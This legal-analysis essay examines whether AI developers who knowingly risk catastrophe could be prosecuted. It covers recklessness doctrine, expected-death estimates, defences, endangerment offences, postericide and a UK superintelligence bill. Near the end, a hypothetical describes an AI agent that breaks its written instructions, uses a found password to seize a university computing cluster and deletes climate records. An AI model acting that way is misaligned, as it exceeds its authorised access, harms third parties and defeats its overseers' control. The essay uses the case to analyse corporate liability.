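The 1946 judgment did not make 60% a minimum, and courts have avoided setting one. Peters's lawyers argued that malice in a drink-driving case required death or serious injury to be "essentially certain". The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania refused to create a special test for drivers and upheld his two murder convictions. It held that malice in every kind of case means consciously disregarding an unjustified and "extremely high" risk of death or serious injury, and explained that the conduct must make such a result "very likely".

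By that standard, a drunk driver can be guilty of murder, but a developer who knowingly took a 10% risk of killing everyone would not be, because a 10% chance is not "very likely". A prosecutor could reply that risking every human life shows the greatest possible indifference to human life. The Model Penal Code's wording leaves room for that argument, but Pennsylvania's judges have tied malice closely to probability. They were thinking about guns and cars, and no court has had to decide how the rule applies when the harm is improbable but practically unlimited.

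### Eight hundred million expected deaths

Public estimates of the danger from advanced AI vary widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects several. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, said 20% in 2023. In a survey of researchers at top AI conferences that year, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the chance of extinction below 0.01%, lower than that of an asteroid wiping us out.

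These numbers don't all measure the same thing. Amodei's estimate includes catastrophes that some people would survive, while Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for extinction within a decade. The survey asked respondents to assume that someone builds AI better than humans at every task. Nobody can check any of the figures against past cases, because there are none.

Suppose a developer believes his project has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. Multiplying the two numbers gives 800 million expected deaths, around ten times the number who died in the Second World War. If the chance is 1%, the expected deaths are 80 million, and if it is one in a billion, they are eight.

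Expected deaths are relevant to whether a risk was reckless, but courts also consider how probable the harm was, what the defendant was trying to do and whether he could have done it more safely. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone amounts to about eight expected deaths. Someone who knowingly kills eight people is a mass murderer, but a company that takes that chance has probably committed no crime, because few juries would call the risk substantial. Malone's game had an expected toll of only 0.6 deaths, and he went to prison for murder. Carmakers know that more than a million people will die on the world's roads next year, but nobody prosecutes them for selling cars, because most societies accept those deaths in exchange for transport.

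Physicists on the American atomic bomb project faced a real version of this choice when they considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a risk at that limit meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Other physicists on the project disputed his account and said their calculations had ruled the disaster out. A 10% risk is more than thirty thousand times the limit Compton remembered.

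If a developer believes the risk is 10%, that risk is substantial regardless of the death toll, because even a one-in-ten chance of killing a single stranger is far more than most purposes could excuse. The death toll would matter more if the developer accepts LeCun's upper limit of one in ten thousand. That chance might be too small to count in an ordinary business decision, but here it still means 800,000 expected deaths, and on Robinson's sliding scale a jury could well find it substantial.

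### What might justify it

A court judges recklessness on the facts as the defendant understood them, but it decides for itself whether his reasons were good enough. Under the *Model Penal Code*, taking the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from law-abiding conduct. There is little precedent on what counts as a good reason because, according to the Australian guide, prosecutors seldom charge anyone whose risk looks justified. A court trying an AI developer would therefore have few earlier rulings to follow.

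A developer's most natural defence is that the expected benefits outweigh the risk. About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence prevented every one of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a 13-year delay would allow nearly 800 million deaths. That is about the expected number of deaths from a 10% chance of extinction. A developer who sincerely believed this, and thought that making the system safe would take decades, could claim that going ahead would save more lives in expectation than waiting.

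But criminal law doesn't generally treat failing to save people as equivalent to killing them. A surgeon who kills a healthy patient to save five others with the organs is a murderer, even though four more people are alive as a result. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would have been born if humanity had survived. And the defence is much weaker if there was a safer way to get most of the same benefits. The judges in Peters's case held it against him that he had turned down a lift home and could have pulled over to find his phone. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed halt would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, but people could keep using existing systems.

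Many developers would say that if they don't build a dangerous AI system, somebody more careless will. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he is in the race because he believes it would happen without him. This argument is strong in some circumstances. If a rival is about to build a system with a 30% chance of killing everyone, and a careful lab can get there first with a 10% chance, going ahead makes everybody safer. Firefighters reason the same way when they burn a strip of forest to stop a larger fire.

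The Model Penal Code has a "choice of evils" defence for such situations. According to *Understanding Criminal Law* (Carolina Academic Press, 2022), the defendant must have believed his conduct was necessary to avoid a harm, and that harm must be greater than the one the law is trying to prevent. The judge or jury, not the defendant, decides which harm is greater. In prosecutions for recklessness, the Code also denies the defence to anyone who recklessly helped cause the emergency. A founder who had helped start the race would have trouble meeting that condition.

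The argument may also fail on the facts, because it works only if the careful lab replaces the careless one. A new competitor may instead make the others hurry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition already pushes AI companies to race ahead at the expense of thorough safety work. Every lab can also make the same argument about its rivals. If courts accepted it from all of them, each could lawfully take part in a race that none of them thought safe.

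Consent is no better as a defence. William Long agreed to the game that killed him, and that did not protect Malone. The eight billion people exposed to the risk from superintelligence have not agreed to it. A defence lawyer could answer that societies consent to shared risks through their laws, which let airliners fly over people who were never individually asked, and that legislators who have heard the warnings have so far let the labs continue. That argument would be respectable if Congress had weighed the danger and licensed the work, but a legislature that hasn't made up its mind has not given permission. Even if Congress did license the work, it could hardly consent for people in Nigeria or Peru.

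Precautions help a defendant to the extent that he reasonably believed they would reduce the danger. Peters touched his brakes at most four-tenths of a second before the crash, and the judges gave that very little weight because it was far too late to help. Reducing the chance of extinction from 10% to 1% would be hugely valuable and would make a lab's managers look far less indifferent to human life, but they would still be running a risk with 80 million expected deaths.

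Whether that is a gross deviation may depend on which industry a jury uses for comparison. The nuclear industry, as Scher and colleagues point out, takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. An AI developer who accepts even a 1% risk of extinction seems to fall far short of that standard, but may look normal compared with other AI developers. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell below the required standard of care, even though most tugs didn't carry one, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. The case suggests that an industry can't make a dangerous practice reasonable just by adopting it, though it concerned negligence and so is only a rough guide to what counts as reckless.

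The argument about rivals is probably the best of these defences for a developer who really believes the risk is 10%. But he would need evidence that a particular competitor was close and more dangerous, and that building first would stop that competitor.

### Crimes of endangerment

Murder and manslaughter require a death, but some offences punish the risk itself. Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code covers anyone who recklessly does something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". The Pennsylvania General Assembly copied this in *Recklessly endangering another person*, which makes the offence a second-degree misdemeanour, carrying at most two years in prison. The grade does not depend on how many people are endangered.

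Courts disagree about whether reckless endangerment requires anyone to have been in actual danger. In 1986, Clarence Meier came out of a North Dakota farmhouse, fired two shots and walked towards two police officers with his rifle pointed at them. The rifle turned out to be empty. In *State v. Meier* (1988), a majority of the North Dakota Supreme Court upheld his conviction for reckless endangerment because the gun might have been loaded and the state's statute requires only a "potential for harm". Courts in Vermont, Alabama and Pennsylvania had required actual danger in similar cases.

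A training run that ends harmlessly is like Meier's rifle. Suppose managers start a run that they think has a 10% chance of producing something lethal, and researchers later show that the method could never have worked. On the North Dakota approach, the managers could still be guilty because they believed the run might be lethal. Under the Vermont rule, they would have a good defence. Robinson thinks most American states would logically want to grade an offence lower when the defendant created no prohibited risk, although the Model Penal Code bases liability on what the defendant believed. A statute on AI would need to settle whether actual risk matters, since experts may never agree on how dangerous a particular run was.

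Catastrophe offences come closer to the scale of harm that dangerous AI could cause. Section 220.2 of the Model Penal Code punishes people who cause a catastrophe by fire, flood, poison gas, radioactive material or "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". Recklessly risking a catastrophe is a lesser offence. Under Pennsylvania's version, reproduced in FindLaw's *Causing or risking catastrophe*, causing a catastrophe is a first-degree felony if done intentionally or knowingly and a second-degree felony if done recklessly. Recklessly risking one is a third-degree felony, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

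Pennsylvania has used the lesser offence against a business. The defendants had poured large quantities of hazardous waste into an abandoned mine that drained into a major public water supply. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985), the state's highest court held that creating the risk was enough, even though the government had contained much of the pollution.

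A prosecutor could argue that AI counts as "any other means", but a defence lawyer would reply that the other items on the list are physical forces and substances, and a computer program is neither. The Allegheny Front's *Climate change attorneys say a Pa. statute could be used to prosecute* describes a law-journal proposal to charge large emitters of carbon dioxide under the Pennsylvania statute, though several lawyers thought it would be hard to persuade a prosecutor to try. An AI case would have far fewer possible defendants, but the danger would be much harder to prove than the warming effect of carbon dioxide.

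In New Jersey, recklessly creating a risk of widespread injury is a crime whatever the means, even if no injury occurs. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instruction, *Recklessly Risking Widespread Injury*, the prosecution must prove that the defendant consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The offence usually carries no more than eighteen months in prison, which is very little for risking human extinction.

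England's closest equivalent is section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022, which replaced the common-law crime of public nuisance and carries a longer maximum sentence, ten years. It applies to a person whose act creates a risk of serious harm, including death, to the public or a section of it, if he intends to create that risk or is reckless about doing so. Prosecutors have mostly used the offence against protesters. In 2024 a judge jailed the climate campaigner Roger Hallam for five years, later reduced to four, for conspiring to block the motorway around London.

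As worded, the public nuisance section also covers a lab in London that knowingly takes an unreasonable risk of killing members of the public. The managers would have a defence if they proved a reasonable excuse, and they would certainly point out that their business was lawful and the government had encouraged it. No prosecutor has brought such a case. A judge might well think that Parliament should decide whether to treat AI research as a public nuisance. The UK bill on superintelligence would define recklessness separately.

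### Postericide and ecocide

In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed an international crime that would fit the danger more closely. She called it "postericide", meaning systematic conduct, intentional or reckless, that is capable of bringing about the near-extinction of humanity. She was concerned mainly with climate change. Nobody has to die for the crime to be committed, so prosecutors would not have to wait for a disaster. McKinnon argues that international criminal law exists to protect humanity as a whole, so it makes little sense for it to ignore the end of humanity.

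One objection is that "fit to bring about" is too vague for a criminal offence, since nobody can identify which tonne of carbon would cause human extinction or which training run would produce a lethal superintelligence. Supporters can reply that juries in criminal cases already judge uncertain dangers, as with the waste in the Pennsylvania mine. This only partly answers the objection, because people could see and measure that waste. In one respect the idea suits AI better than climate change, because billions of people contribute to warming but only a few companies can train the most powerful models.

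A second objection is that the crime might deter people whose work protects humanity, such as researchers who build dangerous models to learn how to control them. The recklessness requirement gives them some protection, since a justified risk is not reckless. But it also means that an international court would have to consider the arguments about benefits and rivals again.

Ecocide has got much further politically. In 2021 a panel of twelve lawyers, convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation, defined it as "unlawful or wanton acts" committed with knowledge of a "substantial likelihood" of severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. "Wanton" means with reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. The panel chose its own mental element because the International Criminal Court's default rule requires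 intent and knowledge, which for a result normally means being aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Few polluters or AI developers are that certain. In 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the court's list of crimes.

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, objected that weighing damage against benefits makes it lawful to destroy nature whenever doing so is useful enough to humans. The panel's defenders answer that without this comparison, the definition could criminalise building necessary roads and houses. The comparison would matter even more for AI, because a developer who expects to end disease and poverty can claim a benefit larger than almost any damage. McKinnon's proposal leaves less room for that defence, since hardly any benefit could outweigh the loss of nearly everyone who might enjoy it.

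The "substantial likelihood" requirement is a further obstacle, because a 10% chance might not satisfy it. Another is that the definition protects the environment, and a superintelligent system might kill people without damaging it. In any case, the United States and China, where most frontier developers work, have not joined the International Criminal Court. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has joined.

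## The UK bill that would punish both intent and recklessness

Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make it a crime to work towards superintelligence on purpose, and a separate crime to risk building it with "reckless disregard". Either crime could bring a life sentence. The bill is very unlikely to become law, but it is detailed enough to show how the two standards would work side by side in a criminal law on AI.

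### From banning the attempt to banning the risk

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill. Its 2024 policy plan, *A Narrow Path*, called on governments to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who later introduced the bill, made a similar proposal in a December 2025 LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, which called for making "the pursuit of superintelligence" illegal. A ban in those terms covers people who are trying to build superintelligence, but not a company that keeps making its models more capable and pays no attention to where that might lead.

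ControlAI's May 2026 draft filled the gap by adding recklessness. According to the *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group wrote it with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. When Sobel announced the bill in July, he accused AI companies of racing recklessly towards superintelligence.

He introduced it on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The government had already refused. It told Figueiredo (*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026) that a ban was not the "right approach", although it was exploring narrower measures on national security.

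The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because the country lacks the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that this overstated the law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) explained that a developer can train lawfully on licensed material, and that one who copies without a licence is more likely to face a lawsuit than a prosecution. The data centre argument is also weaker than it looks, because clause 38 of the draft requires only that a substantial part of the technical, computing or organisational work happen in the UK. A London team directing a training run in Texas could therefore commit an offence.

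The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. That debate evidently didn't happen, because Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described one six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. That month a select committee called for a different law, an AI Safety and Security Bill. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, this law would let a regulator pause high-risk training and would criminalise the misuse of AI for harm. A misuse offence would be much closer to weapons law than to Sobel's bill, since it would depend on what someone did with the AI.

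Burnham sounded far more worried by the end of November. He told MPs that AI was approaching a point where it could improve itself without human direction, and promised to seek an international agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. But the four "guardrails" listed in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* do not include a ban on superintelligence.

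Under the Ten Minute Rule, an MP must give Parliament a bill's title and summary, but not necessarily its full text, according to Parallel Parliament. The May draft is therefore the best guide to how the offences would work, though the September version may differ. The September version's definition of superintelligence, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, matches the May wording except that "capability" replaces "capabilities".

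### Skills that count as steps towards superintelligence

Clause 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage British security because it can overpower or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Unlike the Sanders and Casar bill, this definition doesn't require deciding how many "domains" an AI must master, but nobody can safely test whether a model could defeat the army.

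The drafters therefore rely on "precursor skills", abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. Ministers would have to list at least four of them in regulations:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring money and other financial resources
- developing high-risk technology, such as biological weapons

An AI counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently", with no meaningful human control over the important steps. The fourth skill is very broad because it extends to vehicles "capable of causing physical harm". Read literally, it might cover an AI that could design a car by itself.

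The draft also bans research aimed at getting AI systems to do AI research with little human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, has warned that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Some of that work might already break the ban. A company could avoid the ban by having a person approve the AI's plans before each important stage. Under the draft, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement doesn't count when assessing a precursor skill, but there is no such rule for research, so approval from a manager who barely reviews the plans might be enough.

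The main offences differ in mental state much more than in penalty:

| Clause | What the person does | Mental state | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7(1)(a) | Carries out activities designed to develop superintelligence or help bring it about | Intent | Life |
| 7(1)(b) | Carries out activities that risk doing so | "Reckless disregard" | Life |
| 9 | Deploys or operates a superintelligent system | Intent | Life |
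| 14 | Pursues automated AI research | Intent | Life |
| 13(9) | Fails to take the precautions ministers have prescribed | None stated; a reasonable excuse prevents liability | A fine |
| 19 | Gives false information or destroys records | Intent to conceal | Two years |

A company convicted under clause 7 would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also have to confiscate the model, and normally destroy it.

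### Intending the skill is enough

Clause 7(1)(a) plainly covers a lab that has announced superintelligence as its goal. Clause 7(2) addresses a lab that denies having that goal, by automatically counting activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill as activities designed to help bring about superintelligence.

Suppose a security firm in Leeds trains a model to break into its clients' networks so that the weaknesses can be repaired before criminals find them. The firm's managers have never thought about superintelligence, but they do intend to make the model better at hacking. Under clause 7(2), a prosecutor would need to prove only that intent.

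This solves a problem of proof, since few executives would keep announcing superintelligence as their goal once doing so could send them to prison. But it also makes the offence broader than its name, because the Leeds firm's managers could go to prison for life under a clause headed "Prohibition of ASI development" even if their model were far from superintelligent. Supporters of the bill could reply that superintelligence, if it comes, will come through many improvements of this kind, so a law that waits for the last one will be too late. That is a good argument for controlling dangerous skills, but a less convincing one for treating everyone who improves such a skill as if they meant to build something that could defeat the army.

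Clause 7(3) removes the defences such people would be most likely to offer. They could not defend themselves by showing that they wanted to produce benefits "of any kind", that they followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was a sideline to other research. The Leeds managers could not point to their peaceful purpose, as they could under biological weapons law. The ban also binds the Crown, so government researchers would not be exempt.

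A lab could still use a safety code as evidence. If its written policy forbids training on hacking exercises and its engineers follow it, the policy helps to show that they did not design the training to improve hacking. Clause 7(3) stops a lab from relying on the policy as an excuse only if the lab did design the training to improve hacking.

The word "designed" makes it unclear when junior staff would be liable. An engineer may intentionally clean data for a project without knowing that her managers designed it to improve hacking. On one reading, she has intentionally engaged in an activity designed to improve a precursor skill. A court would probably require her to share the aim, or at least know of it, given the presumption in *Sweet v Parsley* that serious crimes require a guilty mind. The drafters seem to have expected her to rely on the defence in clause 22 instead.

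### Is "reckless disregard" really recklessness?

Clause 8 requires a substantial risk that the person's activities could develop superintelligence or help bring it about. The person must also have "failed to give due consideration to that risk, or proceeded despite it", when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

Someone who sees the risk and unreasonably goes ahead is reckless in the ordinary sense. But someone who never notices the risk can also fail to give it due consideration, and since *R v G* courts have normally treated that failure as negligence at most.

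The clause is even stricter than the old *Caldwell* test. Under *Caldwell*, a person who thought about a danger and honestly but wrongly concluded that there was none could at least argue that he was not reckless, because he had neither ignored the risk nor knowingly taken it. Under clause 8, a manager who considered the danger for ten minutes and dismissed it might not have given it "due" consideration. He could be guilty even if he honestly believed there was no danger, if a reasonable expert would have commissioned a month of tests.

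The comparison with a reasonable person is fair in at least one respect, because a court would compare a leading researcher with other leading researchers. The reference to "resources" is stranger, because it could mean that a poor start-up may lawfully do less checking than a rich company before an equally dangerous training run.

So the clause 8 offence is, in substance, mostly a negligence offence. Parliament can define recklessness however it likes, and a court would have to follow a clear definition. English law already allows life sentences for some people who did not notice the danger they created, including those guilty of gross negligence manslaughter or causing death by dangerous driving. But those crimes require both a death and conduct far worse than an ordinary mistake, and clause 8 requires neither.

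It makes sense to hold frontier developers responsible for risks they should have seen, as well as those they did see, because they are rich, expert organisations with the means to consider the risk properly. But a life sentence is too harsh for failing to see a risk. Parliament could keep life sentences for people who saw the risk and proceeded, and set a much lower maximum for those who should have seen it but didn't.

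### Two presumptions that help the prosecutor

Prosecutors would ordinarily need experts to prove a "substantial risk" of superintelligence, and those experts would disagree. Clause 8(2) avoids that dispute in many cases. The court must presume that the substantial risk existed if the person's activities led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, or had a material connection with one.

The draft doesn't specify whether the defendant may disprove the presumption in clause 8(2). The next subsection applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", so a prosecutor could argue that the drafters deliberately left those words out of clause 8(2). A court would probably still let the defendant challenge the presumption, because the European Court of Human Rights accepts presumptions against defendants only within reasonable limits. If the defendant could not challenge it, a modest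 improvement in an AI's ability to earn money would conclusively prove a substantial risk of superintelligence, which is absurd.

Ministers would have to prescribe precautions for AI developers, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data. Under clause 8(3), a breach of one of these precautions that had a material connection with the risk would be enough to establish the developer's reckless disregard, unless there was evidence to the contrary.

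Together, the presumptions could turn a fairly small failing into a very serious crime. Suppose a lab's filter breaks for a weekend, some hacking manuals get into the training data, and the model becomes noticeably better at hacking. The improvement would establish a substantial risk, and the broken filter would establish that the lab disregarded it. The lab would then need evidence that it had acted reasonably, perhaps by checking the filter daily and repairing it as soon as it failed. Under clause 13(9), the same breach by itself would bring only a fine.

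Obeying the rules would not guarantee an acquittal, either. A court must also consider whether the risk was foreseeable, whether the lab ignored warnings or test results, and what further precautions it took. However, it must disregard precautions meant to manage the dangers of superintelligence rather than to prevent anyone from building it. For example, work on making a superintelligent system obedient would not count in the lab's favour when the court decided whether it was guilty, however much the lab had spent on it.

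### The model that got better at hacking anyway

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reported that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. The removal reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

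The bill would not cover Moonshot's work in China, but a British lab could easily be in the same position. Suppose the bill is law, hacking is on the list of precursor skills, and a London lab filters its data the same way and gets the same scores.

A prosecutor would struggle to prove the intent offence, because the lab wanted a better general model and tried to make it worse at hacking. The prosecutor could argue oblique intent. Anyone who makes an AI much better at writing software can expect it to get better at finding faults in software, and the managers may have thought some improvement virtually certain. But the argument would probably fail, because the offence requires training "designed to" improve that skill, which suggests an aim rather than a side effect. The argument would be much stronger if the engineers had also rewarded the model for solving hacking exercises.

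The reckless offence is a greater threat to the lab. A rise from 33% to 81% looks like a material improvement by any ordinary measure, so the court would presume a substantial risk. The lab's best reply is that the new model should be compared with the one it would have built without the filter, whose hacking ability would have been 9.5 percentage points higher. The draft doesn't specify which comparison to use. Clause 13 describes a material improvement as a meaningful increase in "the AI system's capacity", but that definition applies only to clause 13, and a new model has no earlier capacity of its own. Still, most judges would probably compare the new model with the old one, because the bill is meant to stop these abilities from growing.

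The lab might also argue that a score on a hacking test does not prove that the model can break into real systems on its own. A high score would prove much less if people had to set up each problem and guide the model through the difficult parts.

The verdict would then depend on whether a reasonable lab would have gone ahead, and much of the answer would come from the ministers' regulations. These must cover filtering data, which the lab did, and managing harmless abilities, such as programming, that are likely to spill over into dangerous ones. If the lab filtered out hacking manuals but did nothing about the spillover from programming, it may have breached a prescribed precaution, and clause 8(3) would then presume its disregard as well.

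If the company complied with every rule, the prosecutor would have to rely on what the managers knew and when. Companies usually test a model several times during training. Managers who saw the score reach 60% and carried on would have ignored a test result, and the court must take that into account. Managers who first learned of the score at the end, stopped work and reported it would have a much better case.

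Supporters of the bill might consider a conviction fair. They could argue that if a model still scores 81% after filtering, then filtering is not enough and nobody should build the model. But avoiding the improvement might mean not building a much better programming assistant at all. Parliament could reasonably demand that, but it ought to say so openly rather than leave a jury to infer it from the definition of "reckless disregard".

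### A defence with three parts

Clause 22 extends liability to individuals who are partly responsible for someone else's offence or who take part in the activities behind it. It then gives individuals, but not companies, a defence. They must show *all* of the following:

- They had no intention of taking part in activities that would or might amount to an offence or contribute to one.
- They could not reasonably have known that they were doing so.
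- They took all reasonable steps to make sure that they were not.

This defence could protect the engineer who cleaned data without knowing its purpose, if she had no reason to be suspicious. If her manager told her a plausible story about medical research, she may have had no further reasonable steps to take. The defence would do very little for senior managers. A manager who could not reasonably have known of the risk can hardly have disregarded it recklessly, so would not need the defence, and one who knew of the risk would fail the second condition, however hard he tried to reduce it.

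The defence may also be a reverse burden, which makes defendants prove a point in their own favour. Courts distinguish two kinds. Under a *legal* burden, the defendant must persuade the jury that the point is more likely true than not. Under an *evidential* burden, the defendant only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecutor must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. If the jury thinks there is a 40% chance that the engineer is telling the truth, it must convict her under a legal burden and acquit her under an evidential one.

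Clause 22 requires an individual "to show" the three points, which sounds like a legal burden, but British courts must where possible interpret statutes to fit the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the presumption of innocence. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a man carrying two kilograms of cocaine in a bag said he had not known it contained drugs, which the statute required him to prove. Most of the Law Lords thought a legal burden would be incompatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because a jury could convict someone of an offence carrying a life sentence while thinking he might well be innocent. They read "prove" as requiring only some evidence, although the Human Rights Act had come into force too late to help Lambert.

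The courts don't always do this. *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004) concerned a man in charge of a car while over the alcohol limit, who had a defence if he proved that he was not likely to drive. The Lords upheld the legal burden. The defendant was best placed to know whether he was going to drive, the law had a clear safety purpose, and the maximum sentence was only a few months. In a terrorism case decided in the same judgment, where the maximum sentence was ten years, the Lords reduced the burden to an evidential one by three votes to two.

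A severe penalty doesn't by itself rule out placing the legal burden of proof on the defendant. In *R v Johnstone* (2003), a case about bootleg CDs, the Lords thought a trader should have to prove he reasonably believed he was not infringing a trade mark, even though the offence carried up to ten years in prison. Traders know they have to be careful about counterfeits, and they know where their goods came from.

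Like the CD trader, a frontier developer works in a business that everyone knows to be risky and has records of the precautions it took. Those are good reasons for making its managers prove that they took all reasonable steps, but much weaker reasons for making a junior engineer prove that her state of mind was innocent when she could be imprisoned for life. *Lambert* is the closest precedent for her case, and a court would probably impose only an evidential burden on her, at least for intention and knowledge. Parliament could remove the doubt by specifying the burden, as it did for several defences in the Terrorism Act 2000.

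### Owning up

The threat of a life sentence gives a lab a strong reason to hide an accident. Clause 23 of the draft is meant to counter this by requiring ministers to create a self-reporting scheme, so that people are not afraid to disclose unintended results. The London lab might use the scheme to report its unexpected score of 81%.

A lab would get this protection only if it could show that it had taken prescribed measures to avoid committing an offence. This condition is sensible, because otherwise a careless lab could escape punishment by confessing. But the lab whose filter broke might not qualify, and the authorities would especially want to hear from labs like that. People who report someone else's offence could have their own liability reduced if they come forward before they are under investigation. Separate rules would give whistleblowers immunity if they acted in good faith and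 took reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

The Act would come into force three months after becoming law, but ministers would have six months to set up the self-reporting scheme. For up to three months, a lab could therefore commit an offence with no scheme for reporting it.

### What is left of the distinction when both carry life?

English law doesn't always set a higher maximum sentence for intent than for recklessness. The maximum for causing grievous bodily harm is life in prison if the offender intended it, but five years if the offender was reckless. The Criminal Damage Act 1971, however, allows a life sentence for damaging property whether the offender intended to endanger life or was reckless about it. ControlAI's draft also sets the same maximum for both, but it defines recklessness much more loosely.

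Judges normally punish intent more severely than recklessness, even when both carry the same maximum sentence. Prosecutors who accuse someone of endangering life by arson therefore usually charge the two as separate counts, so that the judge knows from the verdict which one the jury found. They could do the same under clause 7. The draft's list of sentencing factors covers the offender's seniority, precautions and cooperation but, oddly, leaves out whether he acted intentionally.

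A prosecutor who could prove recklessness and ask for the same sentence would have little reason to attempt the harder charge of intent, so he would probably choose recklessness in most cases where a model had actually improved. The intent offence would be needed mainly for projects that never came close to succeeding. For example, a group might set out to build superintelligence with a hopeless method and improve no precursor skill. It would have created no substantial risk, so clause 7(1)(b) would not apply, but it would still have carried out activities designed to develop superintelligence.

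The choice of charge also determines which arguments the defence can use. On a charge of recklessness, the court must consider the lab's efforts to prevent the improvement. On a charge of intent, clause 7(3) excludes good motives and voluntary safety codes as defences, and a low risk, however low, does not excuse the attempt.

Awareness matters again if the police want to act before training starts. The reckless offence consists of taking a risk, so managers who *know* of a substantial risk and agree to take it could probably be guilty of conspiracy, even under the strict rule in *Saik*. Managers who never gave the risk proper thought could not, because people cannot conspire to overlook something. They could face life in prison once the work had begun, but the police could not charge them with conspiracy before then.

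## Whose state of mind counts in an AI company

In an AI company, one employee may see a warning that never reaches the person who approves the training run. If an AI agent then causes harm, it may be impossible to find anyone who both had a guilty mind and took part in the act. The examples so far have mostly avoided this problem by treating a lab's managers as if they all knew the same things and made every decision together.

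Suppose a lab gives an agent two weeks to train a cheaper version of its main product. Its written instructions forbid it to use anyone else's computers. The agent runs short of chips, finds a password in an old file and uses it to take over a university's computing cluster, where it deletes four years of climate records to make room. Nobody at the lab chose this, but several people knew something relevant:

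- A junior engineer had seen an earlier version of the agent try the same password in a test. He filed a routine report and later started the run, as his manager had told him to.
- The safety lead never saw that report, but she knew that agents of this kind often break rules when they run short of resources. She advised the chief executive in writing to cut off the agent's internet access before the run.
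- The head of product wanted to launch before a rival did.
- The chief executive read the safety lead's advice, ignored it and approved the run.

For simplicity, the comparison uses two hypothetical offences, intentionally damaging someone else's data and recklessly damaging it, and leaves out the rules about access that complicate the real hacking statutes.

### Borrowing an employee's mind

A company has no mind, so courts have to treat some person's mental state as the company's. American courts use *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), an employment-law rule under which an employee's acts and thoughts at work count as the employer's. The Supreme Court approved the rule's use in criminal law in 1909, when it upheld a railway's conviction for giving illegal rebates to a sugar company.

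The employee must have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) shows that these conditions exclude little. An employee who disobeys orders can still be within the scope of the job, and the company need not actually gain anything. In a 1972 case, a purchasing agent at a Hilton hotel in Oregon threatened to boycott a supplier that would not help pay to attract conventions to the city. His managers had told him not to take part in the boycott, but Hilton was still found guilty.

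An employee of any rank will do. If the junior engineer in the example was reckless, so was the lab.

### Adding up what employees know

On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from a Boston branch of the Bank of New England by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, but the bank filed no reports until a grand jury sent it a subpoena.

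In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and two others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank but acquitted its customer, McDonough, and two former head tellers accused of helping the bank break the law. The First Circuit upheld the conviction and the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge into compartments and should not be able to plead ignorance because of it.

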